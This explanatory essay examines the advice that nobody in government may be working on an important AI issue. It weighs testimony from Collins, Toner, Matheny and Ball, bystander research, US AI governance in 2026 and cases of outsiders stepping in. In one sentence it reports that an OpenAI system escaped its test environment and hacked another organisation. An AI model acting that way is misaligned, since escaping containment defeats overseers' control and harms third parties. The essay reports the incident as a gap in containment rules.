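# "The adults are not in the room": the advice that government may have nobody working on an AI issue

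## What is the advice, and who gave it?

People who have worked on technology and security in Washington often advise newcomers not to assume that someone in government is handling an important issue, because often nobody is. They give this advice mostly to people considering work in AI policy. They suggest checking whether anyone in government is working on a danger from AI, such as a chatbot that could help a novice make a pathogen, because people who read about such a danger tend to suppose that a team of well-informed officials already has a plan. If there is no such team, an outsider, meaning someone with no government post and no standing in policy when they take up an issue, may be able to do useful work on it much sooner than they would have guessed.

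The advice also circulates as a handful of sayings. "The adults are not in the room" reverses the stock phrase "the adults in the room", which refers to the sober officials who supposedly keep a government out of trouble. "There is no they" is a reply to people who say "surely they have thought of that". The bluntest version is "nobody is in charge". Those who repeat the advice credit it to several people, including Tantum Collins, Helen Toner and Jason Matheny. The evidence for it is mostly testimony from people describing the parts of a very large government that they happened to see, along with some case histories.

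### Collins, Toner and Matheny

Tantum Collins knew almost nothing about AI when he joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He worked there for five and a half years and led a research team. He then spent about a year, across 2021 and 2022, at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the part of the White House that gives the president scientific and technical advice. *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) is a three-hour interview with him published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Collins was a few weeks away from a second White House post on AI at the time, and he spoke as a private citizen.

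Much of what he describes concerns OSTP and the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy across departments. In his rough account, OSTP draws up long-range plans, while the NSC is closer to senior leaders' decisions and has less time for the long term. Dean Ball, who left OSTP in 2025, wrote in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that, apart from offices like the NSC and the budget office, most of the White House has little or no hard power and its staff can only advise. So an OSTP official may work on an issue every day without being able to decide anything about it.

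Helen Toner has worked on AI policy full time since 2016 and joined the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2021, according to *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In 2023 she was one of four board members who voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. Her main job, though, has been at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that she helped to found in 2019 and now directs. CSET studies AI, computer chips and biotechnology for policymakers. It started with the help of a $55 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*). Unlike Collins, Toner knows officials mainly from briefing them and testifying to them.

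Jason Matheny came to government from public health. He worked on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV until 2002, when scientists first built a virus from scratch and he turned to defences against engineered diseases. In a talk to effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, Matheny (2017) said he had joined government to get more funding to researchers he thought smarter than himself. At the time, he directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. He went on to become CSET's founding director, to hold technology and security posts in the Biden White House, and to run RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for government.

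### What they said

All three sayings circulate without a clear source. Matheny's 2017 talk, which predates the Toner and Collins interviews, contains none of them. It seems safer to treat the sayings as other people's summaries of a view than as quotations, and to ask how well they summarise it.

Matheny's complaint was milder, that there were too few people rather than none. He told his audience that most of the topics they cared about had not been "saturated with attention", that government had trouble filling even some fairly junior posts with a lot of influence, and that people who understand both policy and technology were extremely hard to recruit.

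The closest statement to "nobody is in charge" comes from the Collins interview, though the phrasing is mostly the interviewer's. Rob Wiblin suggested that responsibility for AI seemed to fall to "no identifiable actor who really has to think about this holistically". Collins replied, "Yes, this is true." After going through the offices involved, he added that "there isn't a clear coordinating entity".

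Earlier in the same conversation, however, Collins had said there were "absolutely smart, capable people working in government who are worried about" AI-assisted bioterrorism and cyberattacks. That fits poorly with "the adults are not in the room". Wiblin answered, "I'm sure they've got it covered", which is almost exactly the assumption the advice warns against. It is hard to tell from a transcript whether he was joking.

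Toner's version is about analysis. Explaining in 2019 why CSET existed, she told Wiblin and Harris that the work going into detailed questions about AI and national security had seemed "a little bit lacking". In a second interview, which 80,000 Hours published in November 2025, she recalled that a centre devoted to emerging technology and national security had been a fairly novel idea when CSET opened.

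The audience for this advice included potential recruits. Matheny closed his talk by inviting people to contact him about government jobs, "mostly because I really need the help". 80,000 Hours exists to steer people towards careers it considers important, and Wiblin told Collins that its first episode had tried to redirect people to Washington. Wiblin also disclosed in 2019 that CSET's biggest donor was a funder of 80,000 Hours. The testimony may still be accurate, since a director who cannot fill jobs is well placed to know that they are vacant. But he also has a reason to say more about the gaps than about the work already under way, and would-be recruits will remember the gaps.

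### Unstaffed, unowned, or short of expertise

Someone who repeats one of these sayings could mean that the issue is unstaffed, so no official has it as a main task. They could also mean that it is unowned, with several offices working on parts of it but none responsible for the whole, or that the officials working on it know no more about it than a well-prepared newcomer. An issue can easily have one of these problems without the others. For example, forty people may work on it without any office being responsible for the whole, or an office may be responsible for it but have nobody who understands it.

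The people credited with the advice give the least support to the literal reading of "unstaffed". Matheny named nine bodies with a part in preventing or preparing for catastrophes, from the NSC to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and said that there were many others. Collins's list for AI in 2023 was also long. Within OSTP, he listed a small group dedicated to AI, a national security team that handled a good deal of it, and a science and society team that had written the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of what people should be able to expect from automated systems. Outside OSTP, he listed the NSC's technology team, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Science Foundation, the departments of Energy and Defense, the intelligence agencies and Congress.

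Outsiders can also wrongly conclude that nobody is working on an issue. Collins pointed out that nobody in the White House was ranking problems by importance and neglectedness (how little work an issue receives relative to its importance), as some charitable foundations do. Many officials whose work reduced the risks from AI would not have described it in those terms. They were working on biological weapons or hacking, as their offices had for decades, and AI had become part of the job. An outsider who searches for a team with "catastrophic AI risk" in its name may miss them.

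The claim is more plausible when it concerns a narrow question. Governments had plenty of staff working on AI in 2023, but that doesn't mean someone was working on each question within it. Collins observed that the Blueprint and the European Union's AI Act, then still in draft, dealt overwhelmingly with systems that existed or soon would. The alignment of superintelligence, meaning the problem of getting an AI far more capable than people to do what people intend, was almost entirely missing from both. This is evidence only about two documents, and an official somewhere may well have been working on the problem. Still, it is the sort of gap one would expect if many people worked on a topic but nobody worked on a particular question within it.

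Even a single programme can depend on very few people. Matheny gave the example of John Julias, a biologist at IARPA who had a budget of more than $50 million to develop better ways for manufacturers to screen synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Julias paid researchers at Harvard, MIT and elsewhere to do the work, so the issue was staffed, but within IARPA one programme manager largely decided where the money should go.

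Toner offered a smaller version of the same thought in 2019, using an example from Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson. She told Wiblin and Harris that Robert Kennedy influenced decisions during the Cuban Missile Crisis because he was thinking about the effects on civilians more than the others in the room were. Some of the most senior people in the country were in that room, yet a consideration that seems obvious afterwards still depended heavily on one of them. Toner called the example grandiose and said such an opportunity comes perhaps once in many lifetimes, but she thought the principle held for ordinary policy work, where a person can slightly change how things go by bringing different considerations.

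"Unowned" has much better support, nearly all of it from Collins. Wiblin asked him who would have the authority to act if, after a disaster involving AI, everyone agreed that the government had to get into the laboratories and lock the dangerous software down. Collins told Wiblin and Harris that it would depend on the kind of incident. A security flaw in software would fall to one set of agencies, while physical harm might fall to anyone from the local fire department to the FBI or the National Guard. He said the relevant powers were "totally fragmented" because nobody had designed them with AI in mind. He warned that he had done no direct work on this question. He was also fairly optimistic that somebody could do something, after a good deal of initial confusion about which powers to use. So "nobody is in charge" is a fair summary of what he said, as long as it isn't taken to mean that nobody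 can act.

More tellingly, Collins said in passing that he believed both the House and the Senate had AI-focused groups of some kind, but added, "I'm not super clear on what they're doing." He had spent a year on technology strategy in the White House and was about to go back to work on AI. If he could not say what the AI groups in Congress were doing, few others were likely to be keeping track of the government's AI work as a whole. The problem also arose after 2023, when a CNN report found little consensus at the White House about who is ultimately responsible for overseeing AI.

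That leaves expertise, on which the testimony is mixed. Collins spoke of "how thin the bench is" in government for people who know AI well. He worried that many policymakers thought AI consisted only of the large language models behind chatbots, when the leading methods had already changed once within a few years and could change again. A former White House AI adviser told Statecraft, a publication that interviews officials about their work, that many people are "genuinely pre-paradigmatic" on AI, meaning that they lack ready-made concepts for thinking about it. A newcomer who has spent two years reading machine learning papers could well know more about the technology than most people in such a meeting.

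But an official also needs to know how government works, and there a newcomer starts well behind. Collins gave the example of the Department of Energy, which he thought "did wind farms" until he entered government and learned that it oversees much of the country's nuclear development and security. He also found organisation charts a poor guide, because some groups with dull names were very powerful. He learned most of what he needed in one-to-one conversations.

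Some officials know the subject well. Matheny's programme managers typically had graduate training in science or engineering and several years in a laboratory. When Toner testified in 2019 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, she expected the slightly garbled questions people often ask about AI. Instead, she got good questions from people who had read about how the technology worked, though she couldn't tell whether the commissioners or their staff deserved the credit.

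In 2025, Toner told 80,000 Hours that people who worry about having come late to these issues may have an advantage because they bring fresh eyes. She was talking about the debate over superintelligence and human extinction, where she thought a small social circle had settled into shared assumptions. She was not comparing newcomers with government officials, so the remark is not evidence that officials know little.

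The speakers also say that the situation has changed. Collins said in 2023 that Washington still had "a huge shortage" of people with AI expertise, but it was "less bad now" than a few years before. He credited CSET and fellowship programmes that place scientists and engineers in policy jobs. By 2025 Toner was calling CSET's field "a much more crowded space". She welcomed the new think tanks, but other newcomers worked for AI companies, which had been hiring policy staff and pulling the discussion towards their own interests.

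## Why would an important issue have nobody on it, and is that true of AI in 2026?

Even when many people work in a field, some of its issues can have nobody working on them. Collins gave Wiblin and Harris a detailed account of how this happens in Washington. Most of the causes are mundane, and none requires officials to be lazy or stupid.

### How a large government misses things

Governments divide their work by subject, and AI cuts across the subjects. Suppose a new model can find flaws in software and explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Cybersecurity officials have a reason to look into the flaws and biosecurity officials a reason to look into the virus, but neither group is responsible for deciding whether the company should release the model. Collins said AI was so general that it "challenges the taxonomy" of government. AI was also unfamiliar to government, which had done little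 to drive the past decade of progress in machine learning, so no department had grown up around the technology the way the Department of Energy's laboratories grew up around nuclear weapons.

When a question falls between two offices, someone above both has to notice it and give it to one of them. Collins knew of no body that did this for AI in 2023. Without one, work can go to whoever is already closest to it. Dean Ball gave an example in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, who ran the NSC as well as the State Department, reorganised the NSC, and anything "vaguely AI-related" that it had been sharing with OSTP passed by default to Ball. Ball was competent to do the work, but by his account nobody had deliberately chosen him for it.

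People also leave. Collins said that a typical White House post lasts 12 to 24 months, partly because of elections and partly because many staff are on loan from a department for a fixed term. When he left after a year, many of the people he had met on arrival had already gone. Some civil servants stay in one department for their whole careers, but if a White House official takes up an issue on their own initiative, their successor may never hear of it.

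That is more likely because so little is written down. At Google, Collins had found a huge supply of documents and videos explaining how everything worked and which team did what. In government, most of that knowledge was in people's heads. To learn how to use the office printer, he needed a colleague to explain it or find a half-outdated PDF that someone had emailed them five years earlier. He put this down to old-fashioned habits, some legitimate secrecy, and people who knew "how the building works" preferring to keep that advantage.

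The organisation charts that Collins complained about can therefore mislead insiders too. An official who sees an office with the right name on the chart may well assume that it is handling the issue, especially if checking would require an introduction and an informal meeting.

The shortage of technical knowledge makes gaps harder to spot, since an official has to understand a technology fairly well to think of a question nobody is asking. Collins blamed the shortage partly on geography, because the American technology industry and government are thousands of miles apart. He also suspected that security clearances kept useful people out, since officials will be blamed for clearing one spy but probably not for turning away fifty experts on Chinese politics. He had only been through the process as an applicant, though, and said he was guessing about the officials' side.

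Urgent work crowds out important issues that are less pressing. Ball told Statecraft that the White House chief of staff's time horizon is about ten days. A danger three years away is hard to get onto the chief of staff's agenda, even if many people agree that it matters.

Matheny described a different kind of blind spot, in how agencies like IARPA choose research. A programme manager who wants money has to answer the Heilmeier questions, a standard list covering what the project is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in the approach, who cares, the risks, cost and timetable, and how to check whether it worked. Matheny pointed out in Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023) that the list leaves out counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened anyway. He said agencies also tended not to look rigorously at who else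 was funding a problem. An agency can then pay for work that was going to happen regardless, and pass over work that no one else will take on.

Matheny said these agencies also tend not to pursue problems that would be transformative but easy to solve, even when they remain unsolved only because of neglect. He thought this was a mistake. His observation may be the most useful point here for an outsider, since it implies that some problems remain open because they look too easy to funders.

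A programme manager can still consider whether a problem is neglected, even if that isn't on the list of questions. Matheny told Statecraft that he had backed research on human forecasting at IARPA partly because it seemed neglected. When he later ran the agency, he added questions to the list about theft, misuse and how foreign governments might react, but none about neglect.

### Why outsiders assume that somebody has it covered

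It is usually sensible to assume that someone in government is working on an important issue. Few people check whether anybody inspects the bridges they drive over, and they are mostly right not to. Government also looks busy on AI. Collins joked in 2023 that every imaginable part of it had put out some statement mentioning AI, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a statement has thirty people working behind it or none. Outsiders who find no sign of work can also suppose that the real work is classified.

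Psychologists have studied a similar assumption among witnesses to emergencies. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané put each student alone in a room to discuss the problems of college life with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures, and in his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help and choked. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what the others were doing. Darley and Latané varied how many other people the student believed were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

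| People the student thought could hear, themselves included | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Reported within six minutes | Chance that at least one person would report before the cut-off, if all acted independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 85% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 62% | 84% |

Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less duty to act, and less blame for not acting, when others share both. The students who stayed put were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right.

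The last column is calculated from their results. If each of five people has a 31% chance of acting, the chance that none of them does is 0.69 to the fifth power, or about 16%, which leaves an 84% chance that somebody will. So a victim with five listeners would have been about as likely to get help as a victim with one. Real people influence each other, so the exact figures are unreliable, but each person can be much less likely to help without the victim being any less likely to get help.

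Evidence from real streets is more encouraging still. For *Would I Be Helped?* (2019), Richard Philpot and colleagues watched surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. In about nine out of ten, at least one bystander intervened by, for example, calming the aggressor, pulling people apart or consoling the victim. Someone was more likely to step in when more bystanders were present.

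The street footage is more relevant to whether anyone is working on an AI issue, because it shows whether anybody helped. On that evidence, a problem that thousands of people know about should be less likely to go unattended. But the people in the street could see whether someone had already stepped in. Somebody reading about AI at home is more like the student on the intercom, who couldn't see whether anyone else had stepped in, and people in that position most readily leave things to others.

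The analogy suggests why an outsider might hold back, but it is not evidence about whether officials have done so. Government work differs from breaking up a fight because officials are paid to handle particular problems, policies take years rather than minutes, and the work can require a security clearance. The experiments do support the modest point that feeling somebody must be working on a problem is weak evidence when you can't see whether anyone is.

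### How many people work on AI in government now?

The obvious place to look is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models for safety and capabilities. The CNN journalist Gold, in *'It feels like early COVID'*, put its staff at roughly 30 and its annual funding at less than $15 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put the funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

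That counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of Britain's science and technology department, DSIT. The American office is therefore about a third of the size, though American companies build most of the leading models.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. The department hired one in April and fired him within days, ABC News reported. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would fill in. In November he was still doing both jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute also has an interim director, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* page, but its chief technology officer is also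 the prime minister's AI adviser, which gives it much more direct access to the top of government.

OSTP shrank as well. Ball told Statecraft that it had 25 or 30 people covering all of science and technology when he left in 2025, and that he had heard it had 150 under Biden. He thought the smaller office achieved considerably more, and that large White House teams would have spent their time fighting over what counted as biotechnology and what counted as biosecurity. He was judging his own office, but he may be right about writing plans, which a few people can do well. Testing models takes more work, and the size of the British staff probably does help with that.

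These figures exclude people working on AI at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, or at the Pentagon, the Treasury and other departments. So AI as a whole clearly does have people in government working on it.

### Who was responsible as the year went on?

On 5 May CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give it early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. A few days later the announcement disappeared from its website. Sources told Gold that the White House had asked for the removal because the announcement would conflict with an executive order President Trump was about to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

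The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a three-sided dispute behind this. Commerce officials wanted to keep testing in a civilian office, and argued that companies would stop cooperating if intelligence agencies ran it. National security officials wanted those agencies to examine powerful models before release, since Anthropic's Mythos had proved alarmingly good at finding flaws in software. The White House's cyber office proposed a large testing centre under the director of national intelligence. Aides close to the industry thought any such regulation might slow American companies down. On 21 May Trump called off the signing at the last minute. The draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate.

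The order he did sign, in June, gave the main jobs to other offices. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* put three departments in charge of the arrangements for releasing frontier models, the most capable ones: the Treasury, the Defense Department through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. They had to consult several White House offices. According to SOFX's *Trump signs AI order*, companies would volunteer access up to 30 days before a wider release, the NSA would run classified tests to decide which models counted, and the Treasury would lead a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws. The Commerce Department, which had the testers and the agreements with the companies, was not among the three leads.

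Yet the Commerce Department intervened when the government wanted to stop a model that month. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 and a more restricted version, Fable 5. Officials worried that users could get around the safeguards, so the department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. OpenAI also held back its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. The government lifted the restrictions within weeks.

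John Bailey was scathing about this in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026). He complained that the government had given no official notice of what triggered the restrictions or what ended them, and that weaker models with the same reported vulnerability had been on sale since October 2025. He wanted clear rules on who decides, on what evidence and with what notice. The episode also bears out Collins's guess that somebody would find a power to use, since officials used a law meant for exports to get two models off the market within days of release.

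Congress took more interest over the summer. In June the House science committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In August members began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its test results.

In late September Trump brought the heads of the leading companies to the White House, where they signed a voluntary safety pact. He also ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

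Then, on 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordination. Clayton would lead a "Super Intelligence Force" and report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office among the force's members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also listed the vice president and the Treasury secretary.

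Eight days later, news came that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, said they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

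### Is AI unstaffed, unowned or neither?

AI was clearly an unowned issue until October, but Clayton's appointment makes that less clear. He has the job of coordinating the federal effort and direct access to the president, which is more than Collins could point to in 2023.

In practice, AI still seems to have no one in charge. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but its senior staff answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The June order made three other departments responsible for release arrangements. Clayton also oversees 18 intelligence agencies, so AI can hardly be his only concern. Trump described the task force's purpose mainly as keeping America in the lead. But the task force is only two months old, and a coordinator with the president's backing could quickly get these offices working together.

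Administration officials told Gold that spreading the work is the right approach for a technology that affects so many industries. That is reasonable for much of AI policy, because no single official needs to be responsible for AI in hospitals, banks and fighter jets. It works badly when the government has to give one answer, as it had to in June on whether a company could release a model.

Some narrower issues may also be nobody's main task. The best current candidate is checking whether companies keep the promises they made in September. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor them. An official may be drafting a plan, so this is a lead to follow up, not proof of a gap. Another candidate is how companies should contain their models during testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that a system had escaped its test environment and hacked another organisation,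 and Gold found no equivalent for AI of the established safety rules for handling viruses or radioactive material. Someone may be writing such rules now.

Matheny gave Statecraft two more specific examples in 2023. The NSC had no permanent red team to work out how China might respond to a particular American action. An IARPA effort that pooled forecasts from thousands of intelligence analysts had ended around 2019, and to his knowledge nothing similar had replaced it. Matheny had worked in both institutions, so his testimony is well informed, but it is three years old and Rubio has since reorganised the NSC.

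## What happened when outsiders stepped in?

Matheny, who came to government as an outsider, contributed a good deal to the forecasting effort that lapsed around 2019. He had no standing in security policy when he first wrote to the Pentagon, and his case fits the advice best of the better-known ones. The others involve a well-funded think tank, a writer who had worked in policy for ten years, and engineers whom the government invited in. In each case, judging what would have happened without the outsiders is partly guesswork.

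### Matheny's email

After scientists built a virus from scratch in 2002, Matheny began reading whatever he could find on biotechnology and risk, according to *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022), RAND's profile of him as its new chief executive. He kept coming across the name of Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and had urged caution about the field early on. Matheny emailed him, unsure whether he had the right address, and Marshall invited him to meet the next time he was in Washington. A few years later Matheny joined IARPA to work on better ways of detecting biological weapons.

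So at least one official was already worried about the problem. The email introduced Matheny to the national security world, though he was so determined that he might well have found another way in.

Matheny made a clearer difference in forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had spent twenty years collecting forecasts of world events and found that many were not much better than chance. Matheny told Statecraft that IARPA ran tournaments to find the best remedy instead of picking one in advance. Rival methods, based on human judgement, machine learning or both, had to forecast real events, and IARPA then checked which had been most accurate. One effort drew on tens of thousands of ordinary people, according to RAND.

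Averaging many people's forecasts worked well, and in at least one tournament the crowd seems to have significantly outperformed both experts and traditional statistical forecasts. Matheny's explanation was that each forecast combines the truth, random error and systematic bias. Averaging cancels much of the random error. If people's errors are independent, the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so the average of 100 forecasts typically has a tenth of the random error of a single one. Bias only cancels if the forecasters use different information and think in different ways. Averaging the forecasts of a group of consistently accurate people, known as superforecasters, worked even better, but relying on the single best forecaster did not work well.

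The intelligence analysts' scheme used the same approach, and it prompted Britain to start a similar one called Cosmic Bazaar. Matheny said working-level analysts loved the American version, but managers had little reason to keep it going, so it needed senior protection and its own budget. The director of national intelligence and two other senior officials had protected it while he was at IARPA.

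Tetlock's research already existed, so someone else could have funded the tournaments. But Matheny stopped running IARPA in 2018, and the analysts' scheme ended about a year later. The timing is weak evidence that the scheme depended on a few people, and it suggests that an outsider's work may not outlast their time in the job.

### Chipmaking machines

CSET, the think tank Matheny founded next, began studying computer chips in its first year. By then, many people in Washington wanted to restrict China's access to advanced technology, but they had less analysis of which restrictions would work.

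Toner told 80,000 Hours that anyone considering an export control should ask what the other country will do instead. Refusing to sell light bulbs to a country achieves nothing, because the country will buy them elsewhere. A control can work at a chokepoint, where only one or a few companies make something and a new company could not easily replace them.

In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) argued that the main chokepoint was photolithography, the use of light to print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the most advanced machines, which cost more than $100 million each. ASML and Japan's Nikon were the only suppliers of the next best kind. Chip generations are named in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. Khan estimated that without foreign equipment China's factories would eventually fall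 back to 90 nanometres at best, while manufacturers typically made leading AI chips at 16 or below.

He suggested that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan act together and refuse most or all licences to sell these machines to China. He also warned that China might retaliate, that companies might move abroad to escape the rules, and that the leading equipment makers, which earned 15% to 30% of their revenue in China, would lose sales.

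The United States controlled some equipment sales to China as early as 2019. It added controls on AI chips in 2022 and tightened them in each of the next three years. Wiblin named CSET as one of the groups whose analysis led to the controls, and Toner said governments had since controlled the equipment that CSET identified.

It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway. The first controls were already arriving when Khan's brief came out in December 2019. He noted that American and international control lists already covered the machines, but that officials often granted licences. Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) had addressed the wider subject that August in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, and Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bill on technology transfer to China in the spring. The US government would almost certainly have restricted something without CSET's analysis,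 but the analysis probably helped officials choose better targets and may have made them act sooner.

The results fell short of what CSET had recommended. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* advised controlling chipmaking equipment before chips, because a country that could buy the equipment but not the chips would build its own chip industry. By 2025 Toner thought the equipment controls had "not been implemented particularly well or particularly rigorously". The debate had moved to chips, and her colleagues were asking why the government had granted so many equipment licences.

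She also said that people had never agreed on what the chip controls were for. Officials first cited China's military and its human rights abuses, though a drone uses much smaller chips than a data centre. Later they talked about stopping China from building very advanced AI. Then David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defined winning as having a larger share of the chip market, and by that definition, selling chips to China would be a success. CSET could supply a good argument for one control, but it couldn't make successive administrations agree on an aim or enforce the rules.

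### From newsletter to White House

Dean Ball's case is the most striking for its speed. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, host Nathan Labenz called Ball "living proof" that a newcomer to AI can reach the highest levels of influence in as little as a year. Ball started his newsletter in January 2024. Shortly after the presidential election that November, he published a post on what he thought the next administration should do about AI. People about to join the administration contacted him, and he ended up talking to Michael Kratsios, who asked if he would like to join the government.

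OSTP has a small, inflexible budget, so many of its staff formally belong to other parts of government, universities or nonprofits. After Ball received the offer, it took months to find an arrangement for him. When it came through, he had a day to say goodbye to his colleagues and started the following Monday. He stayed for four or five months. 80,000 Hours called him the "main staff writer" of the administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025.

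Ball was new to AI but had spent the previous decade in think tanks, so he already had some standing in policy. The administration wanted a plan and would have found somebody else to write one, so he is more likely to have affected what the plan said than whether there was one. Labenz, who had not voted for Trump, praised the plan's support for testing models and for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Another writer might have left those out, but Ball told Labenz that a staffer's job is to carry out the president's objectives, so it is difficult to say which parts of the plan were due to Ball.

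### HealthCare.gov

Before outsiders arrived, plenty of people were working on HealthCare.gov, the federal website where Americans could buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. It opened on 1 October 2013 and began to fail within two hours. About 250,000 people tried to use it at once, five times as many as the government had planned for, and only six managed to choose an insurance plan that day.

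The health department's Office of Inspector General interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors for a case study published in 2016. The study concluded that the most critical failing was the lack of clear leadership. ThinkAdvisor (2016) reported that the study found no project leader below the administrator at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency building the site. Ruth Ann Dorrill, who worked on the study, told Federal News Network that people at CMS disagreed about which division was in charge.

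The government had also failed to build enough expertise of its own. Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, told a Senate committee that this was because officials had treated software as something to buy, like pens or paper clips, when they should have been hiring people who understood it (Pahlka, 2024, *Testimony of Jennifer Pahlka*).

Three weeks after the launch, the health department announced new leadership for the repair. The US chief technology officer also recruited a team of engineers and managers from leading technology companies. They found that each contractor monitored its own part of the system and nobody could see the whole. One member of the team said that in the early days they often learned from CNN that the site was down. The newcomers, CMS and its contractors moved into one command centre, assigned work by skill rather than employer, and repaired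 the existing code instead of starting again. By 1 December the site could handle heavy use. By the end of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan.

CMS had started repairs within days, and the new managers arrived at the same time as the engineers, so nobody can say exactly how much the engineers contributed. One CMS official told HHS OIG that the agency had needed "an organizational surge", not a technological one. The government would surely have repaired such a prominent site eventually, but the enrolment period ended within months, and a slower repair could have left many people without insurance that year.

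CMS had received warnings before the launch too, including reports from outside assessors it had hired, but had done little about them. It became receptive after failing in public. Mikey Dickerson, who led the rescue, said in Complex Systems' *Fixing government technology, with Mikey Dickerson* that he had tried to help institutions that weren't asking for help, and he advised others not to bother because "It does not make any difference." He partly blamed how civil servants are promoted. They get little reward for doing something exceptional and may suffer if it goes wrong, so the people who reach the top have usually avoided trying.

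An outsider can sometimes go around a slow institution, though, if the public can use the work directly. Patrick McKenzie, the host of that podcast, had run VaccinateCA, a nonprofit that phoned places in California in 2021 to ask whether they had Covid vaccine and published the answers. It didn't have to wait for the state to integrate its databases. Dickerson, who was working on the official plan to do that, said the plan gave nobody information they could use that day. Going around the government wouldn't have worked for export controls, which only a government can impose.

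### The emails that nobody answered

People tell the story of Matheny's email because Marshall replied. Suppose 1,000 people each write to an official, and each has a 1% chance that it leads to a career in government. About ten will later have a true and encouraging story to tell. A newcomer who hears only those ten stories can't tell whether the odds were 1% or 50%. Likewise, the four cases are good evidence that outsiders sometimes make a difference, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how often. Dickerson's account is particularly useful because he also talks about the attempts that failed.

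It is also hard to know why nobody is working on a problem. Matheny told Statecraft that people overestimate how many others are already working on the most important problems. If you can't find out who is working on something after a few days of research, he said, it is probably neglected, and "it's probably up to us to solve it." This is much closer to the advice people credit to him than anything in his 2017 talk. He added that neglect is evidence that a problem will be relatively easy to solve, since many people have already tried and failed to solve the popular problems that remain.

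That is a good argument if nobody has looked at the problem, but a bad one if capable people have looked and decided to leave it alone. In either case, an outsider sees only that nobody is working on it. Suppose that half of all policy ideas are good, and that a careful person who examines an idea will take it up 80% of the time if it is good and 20% of the time if it is bad. An idea that nobody has examined has a 50% chance of being good. If one careful person has examined it and passed, the chance falls to 20%. If two have done so independently, it falls to about 6%.

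The people who declined to act may have been wrong. Officials knew about chipmaking machines in 2019 and often allowed their sale, and Khan had a serious case that they should stop. But he knew they were granting licences and could explain why he disagreed.

### The unilateralist's curse

An outsider can also do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who could each do something that affects everybody, such as publishing the details of a dangerous virus. They all want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether publishing would do more good than harm, and some will get it wrong. If publishing would be harmful, most of them may see that and keep quiet, but the details still get published if just one person misjudges the harm.

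If 20 such people each have an independent 5% chance of mistaking the harmful act for a good one, the chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore about 64%. It would be 23% with five people and 92% with fifty. The seizure victim in Darley and Latané's experiment benefited from the same arithmetic, because only one listener needed to help.

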